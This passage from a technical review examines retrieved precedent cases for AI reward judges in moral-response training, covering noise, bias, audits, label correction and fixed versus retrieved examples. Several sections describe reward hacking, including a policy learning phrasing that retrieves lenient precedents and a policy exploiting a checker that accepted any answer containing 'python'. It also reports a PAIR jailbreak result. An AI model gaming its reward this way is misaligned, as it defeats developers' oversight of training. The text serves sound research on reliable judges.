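The wrong math answers came from the model that the researchers then trained, so the reward reinforced mistakes it already tended to make. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why the studies disagree, since the more optimistic results came from random flips. In a case bank, mistakenly approving something the policy already tends to write is probably more harmful than a random labeling error.

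Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a correct answer, mostly in mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family. For a moral response, developers first have to decide what the true reward is. If they use the share of people who approve, $r$ can take any value between 0 and 1. When 70% of people approve one reply and 40% approve another, the true gap is 0.3, and a judge with $a = b = 0.1$ shrinks it to 0.24. The formula then measures only how closely the judge reproduces people's votes.

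### How the search text affects the reward

If the system searches by prompt alone, the judge sees the same precedents beside all eight replies to the forgiveness request. Suppose those precedents make the judge more lenient and add two points to every score on a ten-point scale. A lie rises from 4 to 6 and a truthful reply from 6 to 8. The gap is still two points, so the bias cancels when training compares the replies with each other or with their group's average. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result for group-normalized rewards. If a judge gives every response in a group the same score, that score does not affect how the reward ranks them.

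The bias doesn't fully cancel if the judge can only approve or reject. Suppose it normally approves 30% of the lies and 70% of the truthful replies, and lenient precedents multiply the odds of approval by seven. It then approves 75% of the lies and 94% of the truthful replies, so the signal, which is the difference between the two rates, falls from 0.4 to 0.19. The chance that all eight replies get the same label, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from, rises from about 1% to 16%. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tracks the proportion of groups with identical labels, and developers could use it to detect precedents that make the judge too lenient or too strict.

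Normalization can also magnify a single mistake. If the judge approves seven of the eight replies and wrongly rejects one truthful reply, the rewards average 0.875, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The rejected reply gets a normalized reward of about −2.6, and each of the others gets 0.4.

A bias that raises the odds of approval equally for every reply can weaken the signal but can't reverse it, because truthful replies remain more likely to be approved. Searching by prompt ensures that the judge sees the same cases for competing replies, but those cases may not affect every reply equally. For example, the approved dementia case might make the judge more lenient toward lies while making truthful replies seem unkind.

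If the search also uses the response, the bias can differ between replies, and the policy can learn to write replies that retrieve favorable precedents. Suppose that for a plain version of the lie, the search retrieves case C, the lie told to change a will, and the judge approves 30% of the time. For a version that mentions that the father forgets things, the search retrieves the dementia case and the judge approves 60% of the time. If the judge approves truthful replies 50% of the time, training favors the version of the lie that mentions his forgetfulness. As long as the policy occasionally writes such a phrase, training will make the phrase more common, even if the policy has no information about the case bank.

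That argument rests on how training works rather than on an experiment. Related experiments do show policies exploiting whatever wins approval. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a faulty checker for an arithmetic task accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar trick worked only half the time, the policy did not adopt it. The harm depended on how much the trick raised the reward and how often the policy used it at the start of training. The risk from favorable precedents may therefore be small if rewording rarely changes which cases are retrieved.

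One method combines the two kinds of search. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models to make fewer factual errors. They gathered up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance, then used the prompt and response together to search only those pages during training. Another model gave the response 0 if it contradicted the retrieved passages and 1 otherwise. The researchers fixed the pages in advance to save computation, but this also stops a response from bringing in documents gathered for other prompts. A moral judge could similarly retrieve 30 cases by prompt and then use the response to choose among them. The policy could still influence which of those 30 cases the judge uses, but it couldn't bring in others.

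Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the case against pass/fail labels. On a general test of response quality, performance fell by 1.4% with their pass/fail reward and by 22.8% with a graded factuality reward. They argue that graded rewards let a policy gain partial credit by changing its style. For a moral judge, graded scores preserve more information when precedents bias every reply the same way, but they may give the policy more ways to game the judge.

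### Training the policy on cases

Jin and colleagues trained models on safety cases with a method they call case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA). It avoids some of these problems by keeping the cases out of the reward, which depends only on whether the policy refuses and gives reasons. They defined twelve categories of harmful request, such as violent crime, and showed cases illustrating the request's category to the policy.

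CADA selects cases by category rather than similarity and gives them to the policy rather than a judge. If a misleading case leads the policy to help with a harmful request, the policy receives a reward of −1 and training discourages the mistake, whereas training would reinforce the mistake if the case led a judge to approve the response.

This protection exists only because refusal was the right answer to every training request. If the training set accidentally included a harmless request, the reward would train the policy to refuse it, whatever the cases implied.

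Putting the cases in a model's prompt without training on them had mixed results. CADA training made LLaMA-3-8B more resistant to the automated attack PAIR, but putting the short code and cases in its prompt raised the attack's success rate from 44.4% to 72.2%. A long, detailed code raised it to 78.3%. For Deepthought-8B, a model that reasons before answering, putting the cases in the prompt cut the success rate to 48.4%, much further than training did.

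Jin and colleagues did not use an AI judge because the policy's reasons were generally sound when it refused correctly. This avoids a judge's errors, but it gives bad reasons the same reward as good ones.

### Auditing by region

To find a reversed reward, developers have to measure the judge's errors separately for different kinds of request. A random audit is inefficient because it would check few responses from the bad region, only about 50 out of 500 labels in the earlier example. If half of those 50 responses were good and half bad, the estimated signal there would be −0.2 with a margin of error of about 0.27, which is too wide to show whether the reward was reversed. Checking 50 good and 50 bad responses from that region would narrow the margin to about 0.19.

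Developers may not know in advance which regions to check, but if they log the precedents behind every label, they can group the labels by precedent and compare a sample from each group with people's verdicts. Once they find a bad precedent, they can use the log to find when the error first entered training and restart from a policy saved before that point.

Yue and Vance also recommend testing the judge before training by giving it answers known to be right and counting its rejections by category. A test of moral judgment would use responses that large panels clearly approved. Adding responses the panels clearly rejected would also measure false accepts.

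Audits need to be repeated because the policy's responses change during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That study compared different models instead of following one through training, but a policy could likewise become more persuasive as it trains.

Developers can also use the measured error rates to correct the rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to carry out tasks on desktop computers. A judge looked at the final screenshot and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers measured the judge's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux, then adjusted each label:

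$$\text{corrected reward} = \frac{\text{label} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

The correction recovers the true reward on average if the estimates of $a$ and $b$ are accurate. With a separate agent for each operating system, it raised the success rate from 14.9% to 20.3% on macOS, from 35.7% to 44.2% on Windows and from 41.8% to 43.2% on Linux.

In the region with the bad precedent, using the overall rates of 0.15 would leave the reward reversed. With the local rates of 0.6, an approval becomes −2 and a rejection becomes 3, so good responses correctly average 1 and bad ones 0. But the formula is unreliable when $a + b$ is close to 1. At $a = b = 0.49$, an approval becomes 25.5 and a rejection −24.5, so a small error in the estimates can reverse the reward or greatly inflate it. Sumyk and Kosovan assume that $a + b$ is below 1. If an audit finds that it isn't, fixing the precedent is safer than inverting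 the judge's labels.

### Repeated judging and lower weights

Averaging several judgments of the same response reduces random errors. One sign of such errors is a judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured in 5–9% of evaluations in *Voting with the Graph*. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, however. If the judge is given the same bad precedent each time, it will probably repeat the same mistake.

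Varying the precedents can turn part of that bias into random error. Suppose one of nine relevant stored cases is bad, and each judgment uses three of the nine chosen at random. The bad case appears in a third of the judgments. If each of the judge's error rates is 0.6 with the bad case and 0.1 without it, each averages $0.6/3 + 0.1 \times 2/3 = 0.27$, and the signal is 0.47 instead of −0.2. A majority vote over five such judgments would be wrong about 12% of the time.

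This requires 40 judgments for a group of eight replies, and it fails if the other cases contain the same mistake. It is also less useful when the bad precedent is the only close match, because the alternatives may be irrelevant. Even then, frequent changes in the judge's verdict would show that the verdict depends on which cases the search returned.

When the relevant precedents conflict, developers can give the resulting label less weight in training. One possible weight is twice the distance between the average approval and 0.5, which is an even split. The earlier pair of conflicting precedents averaged 0.55, so its weight would be $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$. Unanimous precedents would have a weight of 1. Developers should apply the weight after normalizing the group's rewards, because normalization would cancel any factor that all the replies share.

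A result in Gupta and Joshi's review supports reducing the weight of doubtful labels rather than discarding them. In one set of mathematics experiments, models learned from the answer that won most of their own votes. Using an unreliable checker to weight the votes improved results, but using it to discard votes made them worse.

Precedents are most likely to conflict on the moral dilemmas where the written principles give the least guidance. With lower weights, the policy would learn less from those requests unless people supplied more verdicts. The method also misses errors that produce no conflict. A label based on a single mistaken precedent, or on four precedents in which a lie was approved and none in which one was rejected, would still get full weight. Developers can lower the weight when few independent cases support a label, but they need audits against people's verdicts to catch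 several cases that share the same mistake.

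## Retrieved cases compared with fixed few-shot examples

Developers could avoid many retrieval errors by using *fixed few-shot examples*, the same few worked cases for every target. They could also put the whole case bank in the prompt, which requires neither selection nor search.

| | Fixed examples | Retrieved cases | Whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the target | Usually low | High if the search works | Relevant cases sit among many others |
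| Rare cases | Mostly missing | Covered if the bank has them | Covered if the bank has them |
| Standard across targets | The same | Varies with the neighbors | The same |
| Reproducing a label | Needs the prompt and the model version | Also needs the search settings and a copy of the bank | Needs the model version and a copy of the bank |
| Audit | Read a few cases once | Check the logged cases for each label | Hard to tell which cases mattered |
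| One bad entry | Affects every target, but is easy to spot | Affects the targets most like it | Appears beside every target, among many sound cases |
| Cost and delay | Short prompt, no search | Short prompt and a search | Long prompt, no search |

### One yardstick or many

The main trade-off is that retrieved cases fit each target better than fixed examples do, but they change the standard of comparison from one target to the next. Suppose the fixed set contains a white lie about a gift (approved), a hidden fault in a used car (rejected), a diagnosis that a doctor conceals at the family's request (rejected) and a secret kept for a friend (approved). These cases give the judge little help with the forgiveness message, but it compares every lie with the same four cases, so developers can measure their effect once and correct for it.

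Retrieval can lead the judge to apply different standards to nearly identical requests. One user wants to falsely tell a dying father that his son forgives him, and the search returns the approved dementia case. Another wants to falsely tell a dying mother that her sister forgives her, and the search returns the rejected case of the nurse who invented a message from a patient's wife. The judge might then approve one lie and reject the other for no good reason.

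These differences between prompts matter less when training only compares replies to the same prompt than when developers fine-tune on every approved response or track the approval rate to see whether the policy is improving. A rise in that rate could come from new cases in the bank instead of better responses.

Wrong verdicts in the case bank also affect the two methods differently. If 10 of the 1,000 cases have wrong verdicts, a random set of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one. If that set is fixed and does include one, the judge sees the error with every target. If retrieval returns all cases equally often, the judge will almost certainly see errors with some targets, but only about 5% of them. In practice, people can check five fixed cases very carefully, and a judge is less likely to copy their verdicts because they seldom resemble the target.

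### Nearest neighbors since GPT-3

Choosing examples by similarity became popular with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used embeddings to find the labeled examples nearest to each input. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest.

They also had GPT-3 classify film reviews as positive or negative after seeing three examples. Accuracy was 92.0% with the nearest examples and 88.0% with random ones. A majority vote among the nearest examples scored only 50.2%, no better than guessing, so GPT-3 was doing more than repeating the most common label. But after the researchers trained the embedding model on sentiment labels, the vote alone reached 92.5% and GPT-3 raised that only to 93.4%, which suggests that a language model can add little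 when the search already captures the right kind of similarity.

The random condition drew new examples for every review, so it doesn't show how well a carefully chosen fixed set would have worked. The choice of examples could matter a lot, since accuracy on a different group of reviews ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of examples.

*Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, found smaller gains. It tested two open models on five text classification tasks, giving them one example per category. Choosing the examples by BM25 keyword search instead of at random raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 77.8% to 80.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, BM25 lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.9% to 65.6%.

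Wang and colleagues also tried 1,000 random sets of examples for each test item. When Llama rated sentiment on a five-level scale, it was nearly always right on 44% of the items and nearly always wrong on 38%, whichever set it was given. The choice among random sets therefore mattered mainly for the remaining 18%. Developers could run the same test on a moral judge before building a retriever. The test may underestimate the benefit of retrieval, because a random set will rarely include the one close precedent that would correct the judge.

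### MemAlign

*MemAlign*, from the data and AI company Databricks, gives the judge retrieved examples along with general guidance that it always sees. It was built for judges whose generic standards differ from those of experts. In one example, a customer complains about being charged twice, and a support bot correctly explains that one charge will disappear within days. A judge approves the reply, but an expert rejects it as too cold.

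The expert explains the objection in ordinary language. The system turns the explanation into a general guideline and stores the specific example. For each new target, the judge receives every guideline and the five most similar stored examples.

Databricks compared MemAlign with three *prompt optimizers*, programs that test many versions of a prompt on labeled data and keep the best. The company used up to 50 training examples per dataset, with GPT-4.1-mini as the main judge, and ran each experiment three times. The tasks covered correctness, faithfulness to a source, safety, preferences between two responses, and fine-grained criteria such as the use of humor. On unseen examples, MemAlign was better at judging correctness and about as good on the other tasks. Across ten datasets with fine-grained criteria, adapting the judge with MemAlign cost about $0.03 and took 40 seconds, compared with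 $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes with the optimizers.

On examples it had already seen, MemAlign often exceeded 90% accuracy, while the optimizers often stayed between 70% and 90%. This result is weaker evidence of good judgment, because the search may return a stored copy of the example the judge is labeling.

Databricks also tested removing the guidelines and the stored examples from the memory separately, on one dataset about interpreting technical jargon. Performance fell in both cases. The examples therefore helped, but fixed examples might have helped as much as retrieved ones. A clean test would keep the guidelines and replace the five retrieved examples with five fixed ones, but Databricks didn't report one. The comparison with prompt optimizers doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval either, because the optimizers also produced different instructions and learned from labels instead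 of explanations.

Searching the memory can add 0.8 to 1 second to each judgment. For 10,000 prompts with eight replies each, searching once per reply would take 18 to 22 hours if the searches ran one after another. Searching once per prompt would take two to three hours. Running searches in parallel would shorten both times.

### How much fixed examples help

Fixed examples are easy to use, but their benefits have been inconsistent. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 29 judging tasks, such as rating summaries and assessing medical questions. They gave each model one example per label, chosen from cases on which people agreed. Average agreement with people rose by 0.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.14% for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4% for Llama 3 70B. Results varied widely between tasks. When Claude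 rated the fluency of summaries, for example, its agreement with people rose from 4.5% to 35.6%.

Simply translating the models' labels into human labels helped much more. The researchers used up to 100 labeled examples to learn which human label usually matched each model label. In one medical task, a nurse often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". Replacing "non-serious" with "not medical" raised agreement from between 5% and 11% to between 68% and 80%. Much of the disagreement on that task came from how the models used the labels, which developers can correct without finding relevant examples.

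This translation would do little for a judge that only approves or rejects, because it can only keep the verdicts, swap them or make them all the same. If the judge approves both the forgiveness lie and a truthful reply, translating its labels cannot separate them, but a relevant precedent might.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), adding a scored example from a different category to the judge's prompt worked as well as adding a good one from the same category. Adding an example raised accuracy from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%. Pooling eight judgments raised it to 81.5% without examples, and adding examples then changed it by at most half a percentage point.

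Small judge models gained more in *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which tested compliance with AI rules on 44 cases. Five fixed examples per criterion raised agreement with the reference labels by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 points for three models. A fourth model's average barely changed, but its agreement rose by 43.7 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. Developers should therefore test a fixed set of examples separately on each kind of moral question.

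Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, studied AI judges of counseling replies, a task closer to moral advice. Two worked examples lowered accuracy for all three models they tested, while retrieval raised it. GPT-4o-mini chose the better of two replies 83.7% of the time with neither, 82.7% with the examples and 85.8% with retrieval. However, the retrieved text was background knowledge about therapy, not decided cases.

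### Choosing examples when people disagree

Similarity may be a poor way to choose examples when the task is to predict how people will disagree. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on hate speech, offensive language and abusive language. They chose one example per label by BM25 similarity, embedding similarity, how much annotators had disagreed about it, or similarity first and then disagreement.

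One condition chose the most disputed examples in the whole collection, so every target got the same set. Its results were inconsistent, perhaps because the examples were too ambiguous to help. BM25 worked better than embeddings. Combining similarity with disagreement improved predictions of how annotators split.

Retrieving similar examples with BM25 gave no clear advantage over using no examples. The researchers measured the distance between the predicted and actual split of annotators' labels, where 0 is a perfect match. The best scores on the three datasets were 0.19, 0.18 and 0.14 with BM25 examples, and 0.19, 0.14 and 0.14 without examples. The study had no condition with randomly drawn examples, so it can't isolate the effect of similarity.

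In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) compared similar examples with random ones. They showed three models ten texts that an annotator had already labelled, then asked them to predict how that annotator would label another text. The ten were either similar to the target text or a random sample with roughly the annotator's usual mix of labels. GPT-4o's error scores for individual annotators differed by no more than 0.01 between the two methods on any of the four datasets. Similar examples were better for detecting irony with all three models, while random samples usually gave better predictions of the overall split in annotators' labels on the other tasks.

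The random samples showed how each person used the scale. One annotator rated sentence pairs 0 much more often than the others did, and the models reproduced this habit, particularly when given a random sample with the usual mix of labels. Similarly, a representative sample of moral cases could show how readily a panel excuses lies, which the two or three closest cases might not show.

### Direct comparisons in judging

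*DA-RAC*, a Microsoft paper by Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), reports the most direct test of fixed against retrieved precedents. Judges chose the better of two responses to a question. The paper's method retrieves the five precedents with the most similar questions and lists them in order of similarity. The fixed sets contained random precedents, typical ones from near the center of the collection, or deliberately varied ones. The table shows percent accuracy on 50 questions, averaged over three runs.

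| Precedents shown | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| Fixed, random | 52.0 | 76.0 |
| Fixed, typical | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| Fixed, varied | 64.7 | 80.7 |
| Retrieved | 91.3 | 84.7 |

With GPT-5.1, retrieval beat the fixed set of varied examples by four points, or two questions out of 50, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.149). The lead was much larger with GPT-4o-mini, but the dataset makes it hard to interpret. The response that people preferred was always labeled 0, so 0 was the right answer in every precedent. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a judge that always answered 0 would score 100%.

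A judge could therefore do well by copying the precedents' label, and models are more likely to copy from similar examples. Copying would also explain why GPT-4o-mini outperformed the stronger GPT-5.1 when both saw retrieved precedents. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judgment.

The method makes verdicts easier to audit because it logs the precedents behind each one and checks whether a judge without examples had matched human judgments on them. If the nearest precedents include some that such a judge gets right and some it gets wrong, the system can send the target case to a person.

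Judges can be inaccurate even when they are given very relevant examples. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges graded mathematics solutions after seeing one strong and one weak solution to the same problem, each with its grade. Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct grade to 58.5% of synthetic solutions but only 38.3% of human-written ones.

Examples can also shift a judge's standard without resembling the case being judged. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model to read example preferences and apply them to new responses. With randomly drawn examples, its accuracy on a general test rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, compared with 70.2% for a conventional reward model.

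The researchers then reversed some of the preferences in examples from a safety dataset and tested the model on moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, the model followed the reversed preference on a share of dilemmas that differed from the share of reversed examples by an average of 7.6 percentage points. A fixed set of examples can therefore determine the standard a model applies to moral cases the examples don't cover, and mistakes in the examples can distort that standard.

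Hong and colleagues also used the model to supply rewards in mathematics training, with eight example pairs in its prompt. The resulting policy solved 53.8% of test problems, compared with 50.4% for a policy trained with an exact answer checker. A policy trained with another version of the reward model, which had a different training setting, solved only 50.2%. The experiment shows that a reward model given examples can provide useful rewards for training, but it did not compare fixed examples with retrieved ones.

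### Putting the whole bank in the prompt

Putting the whole bank in the prompt gives every target the same cases and avoids the risk that a search will miss one. The main drawback is the length of the prompt. If each case takes 300 tokens (the word fragments that models process), five retrieved cases take 1,500 tokens, 50 cases take 15,000 and 1,000 cases take 300,000. MemAlign's 50 training examples would probably have fit in one prompt, but prompts grow quickly with larger sets. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024), going from one example to 512 made a judge's prompt about 280 times longer.

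Many AI providers can process the unchanging start of a prompt once and reuse the result. This lowers the cost of using fixed examples or including the whole case bank, but it helps less with retrieved cases because they change with each target response.

Long prompts can also reduce accuracy. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested 12 models with long lists of examples. The best models performed well with up to 64,000 tokens on tasks where a model needs only the examples most similar to the target. But many models became much worse at just 16,000 tokens on tasks where a model has to learn from all the examples together. Newer models can probably handle longer prompts, but the distinction between the two kinds of task still matters.

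Moral judgment can involve both kinds of task. The judge only has to find the dementia case among the others to use it for the forgiveness message, but it has to combine many cases to learn how readily people excuse kind lies. Retrieval is unnecessary if a prompt containing the whole bank is affordable and the judge performs at least as well with every case as with the nearest few. Developers should also check that the verdict stays the same when a relevant case is moved to the beginning, middle and end of the prompt.

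Giving the judge all the cases makes it harder to tell which ones influenced the verdict. Developers can ask the judge to cite its precedents, then remove those cases and rerun the judge. If the verdict never changes, the citations may not reflect what influenced it.

A prompt can also combine fixed and retrieved examples. *STAYKATE* (2024), a method tested on scientific text, combines a fixed set of representative examples with the nearest neighbors of each target. A prompt for a moral judge could include three fixed cases that illustrate the general standard and two retrieved cases that share important facts with the target.

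### Designing a fair comparison

A fair experiment would use the same bank, judge and written principles throughout and change only how the cases are chosen. With six cases per prompt, always three approved and three rejected, it could compare these conditions:

| Condition | Cases the judge sees |
|---|---|
| No cases | None |
| Fixed | The same six for every target, repeated with ten different sets |
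| Random | Six new cases drawn at random for each target |
| Retrieved | The nearest three approved and nearest three rejected cases |

Comparing the retrieved and random conditions shows what relevance adds, and comparing the random and fixed conditions shows the effect of changing the cases from target to target. Repeating the fixed condition with ten sets keeps the result from depending on one lucky set. Researchers should also include the best fixed set they can find on separate practice cases, since a careful developer would use that. A whole-bank condition can't match the other conditions in number of cases, but it would show whether any selection is necessary.

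Balancing the labels evenly removes information about how often people approved similar cases, so a second run could keep the natural mix of labels in the retrieved cases and use the same mix in each target's random cases. Researchers could also take a plain vote among the retrieved cases, as Liu and colleagues did, to see whether the judge improves on retrieval alone.

The target cases need verdicts from large panels. The case bank must not contain reworded copies of the targets, because the judge could then score better with retrieved cases just by copying the answers. Researchers should report false accepts and false rejects separately, for both rare and common cases. They can also test whether the judge applies a consistent standard by giving it two paraphrases of each target and counting how often its verdicts differ.

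Fifty targets are too few to detect a modest difference in accuracy. Suppose one method is four points more accurate, and on 12% of targets exactly one of the two is right. Researchers would need about 600 targets for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would then have to train a policy with each method and have people compare the replies to find out whether the difference matters for training.

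### When to use each method

Fixed examples work well for a narrow range of questions in which the same considerations recur. They also work well when the judge interprets the cases correctly but its labels are generally too strict or too lenient, or when every label has to follow one published standard.

If the bank has only a few dozen cases, developers can try putting all of them in the prompt before they build a search system. This works best when the bank changes rarely and the judge handles long prompts reliably.

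Retrieval is most promising when the case bank is large and varied and contains close precedents for most targets, especially if the verdict depends on facts that the written principles don't cover. It also needs accurate stored verdicts, a search that finds cases with morally relevant similarities, and a judge that uses the facts of a precedent instead of copying its label. If developers can't meet these conditions, the judge may do better with no cases. In the refund study, even correctly decided precedents lowered the two largest models' agreement with people.
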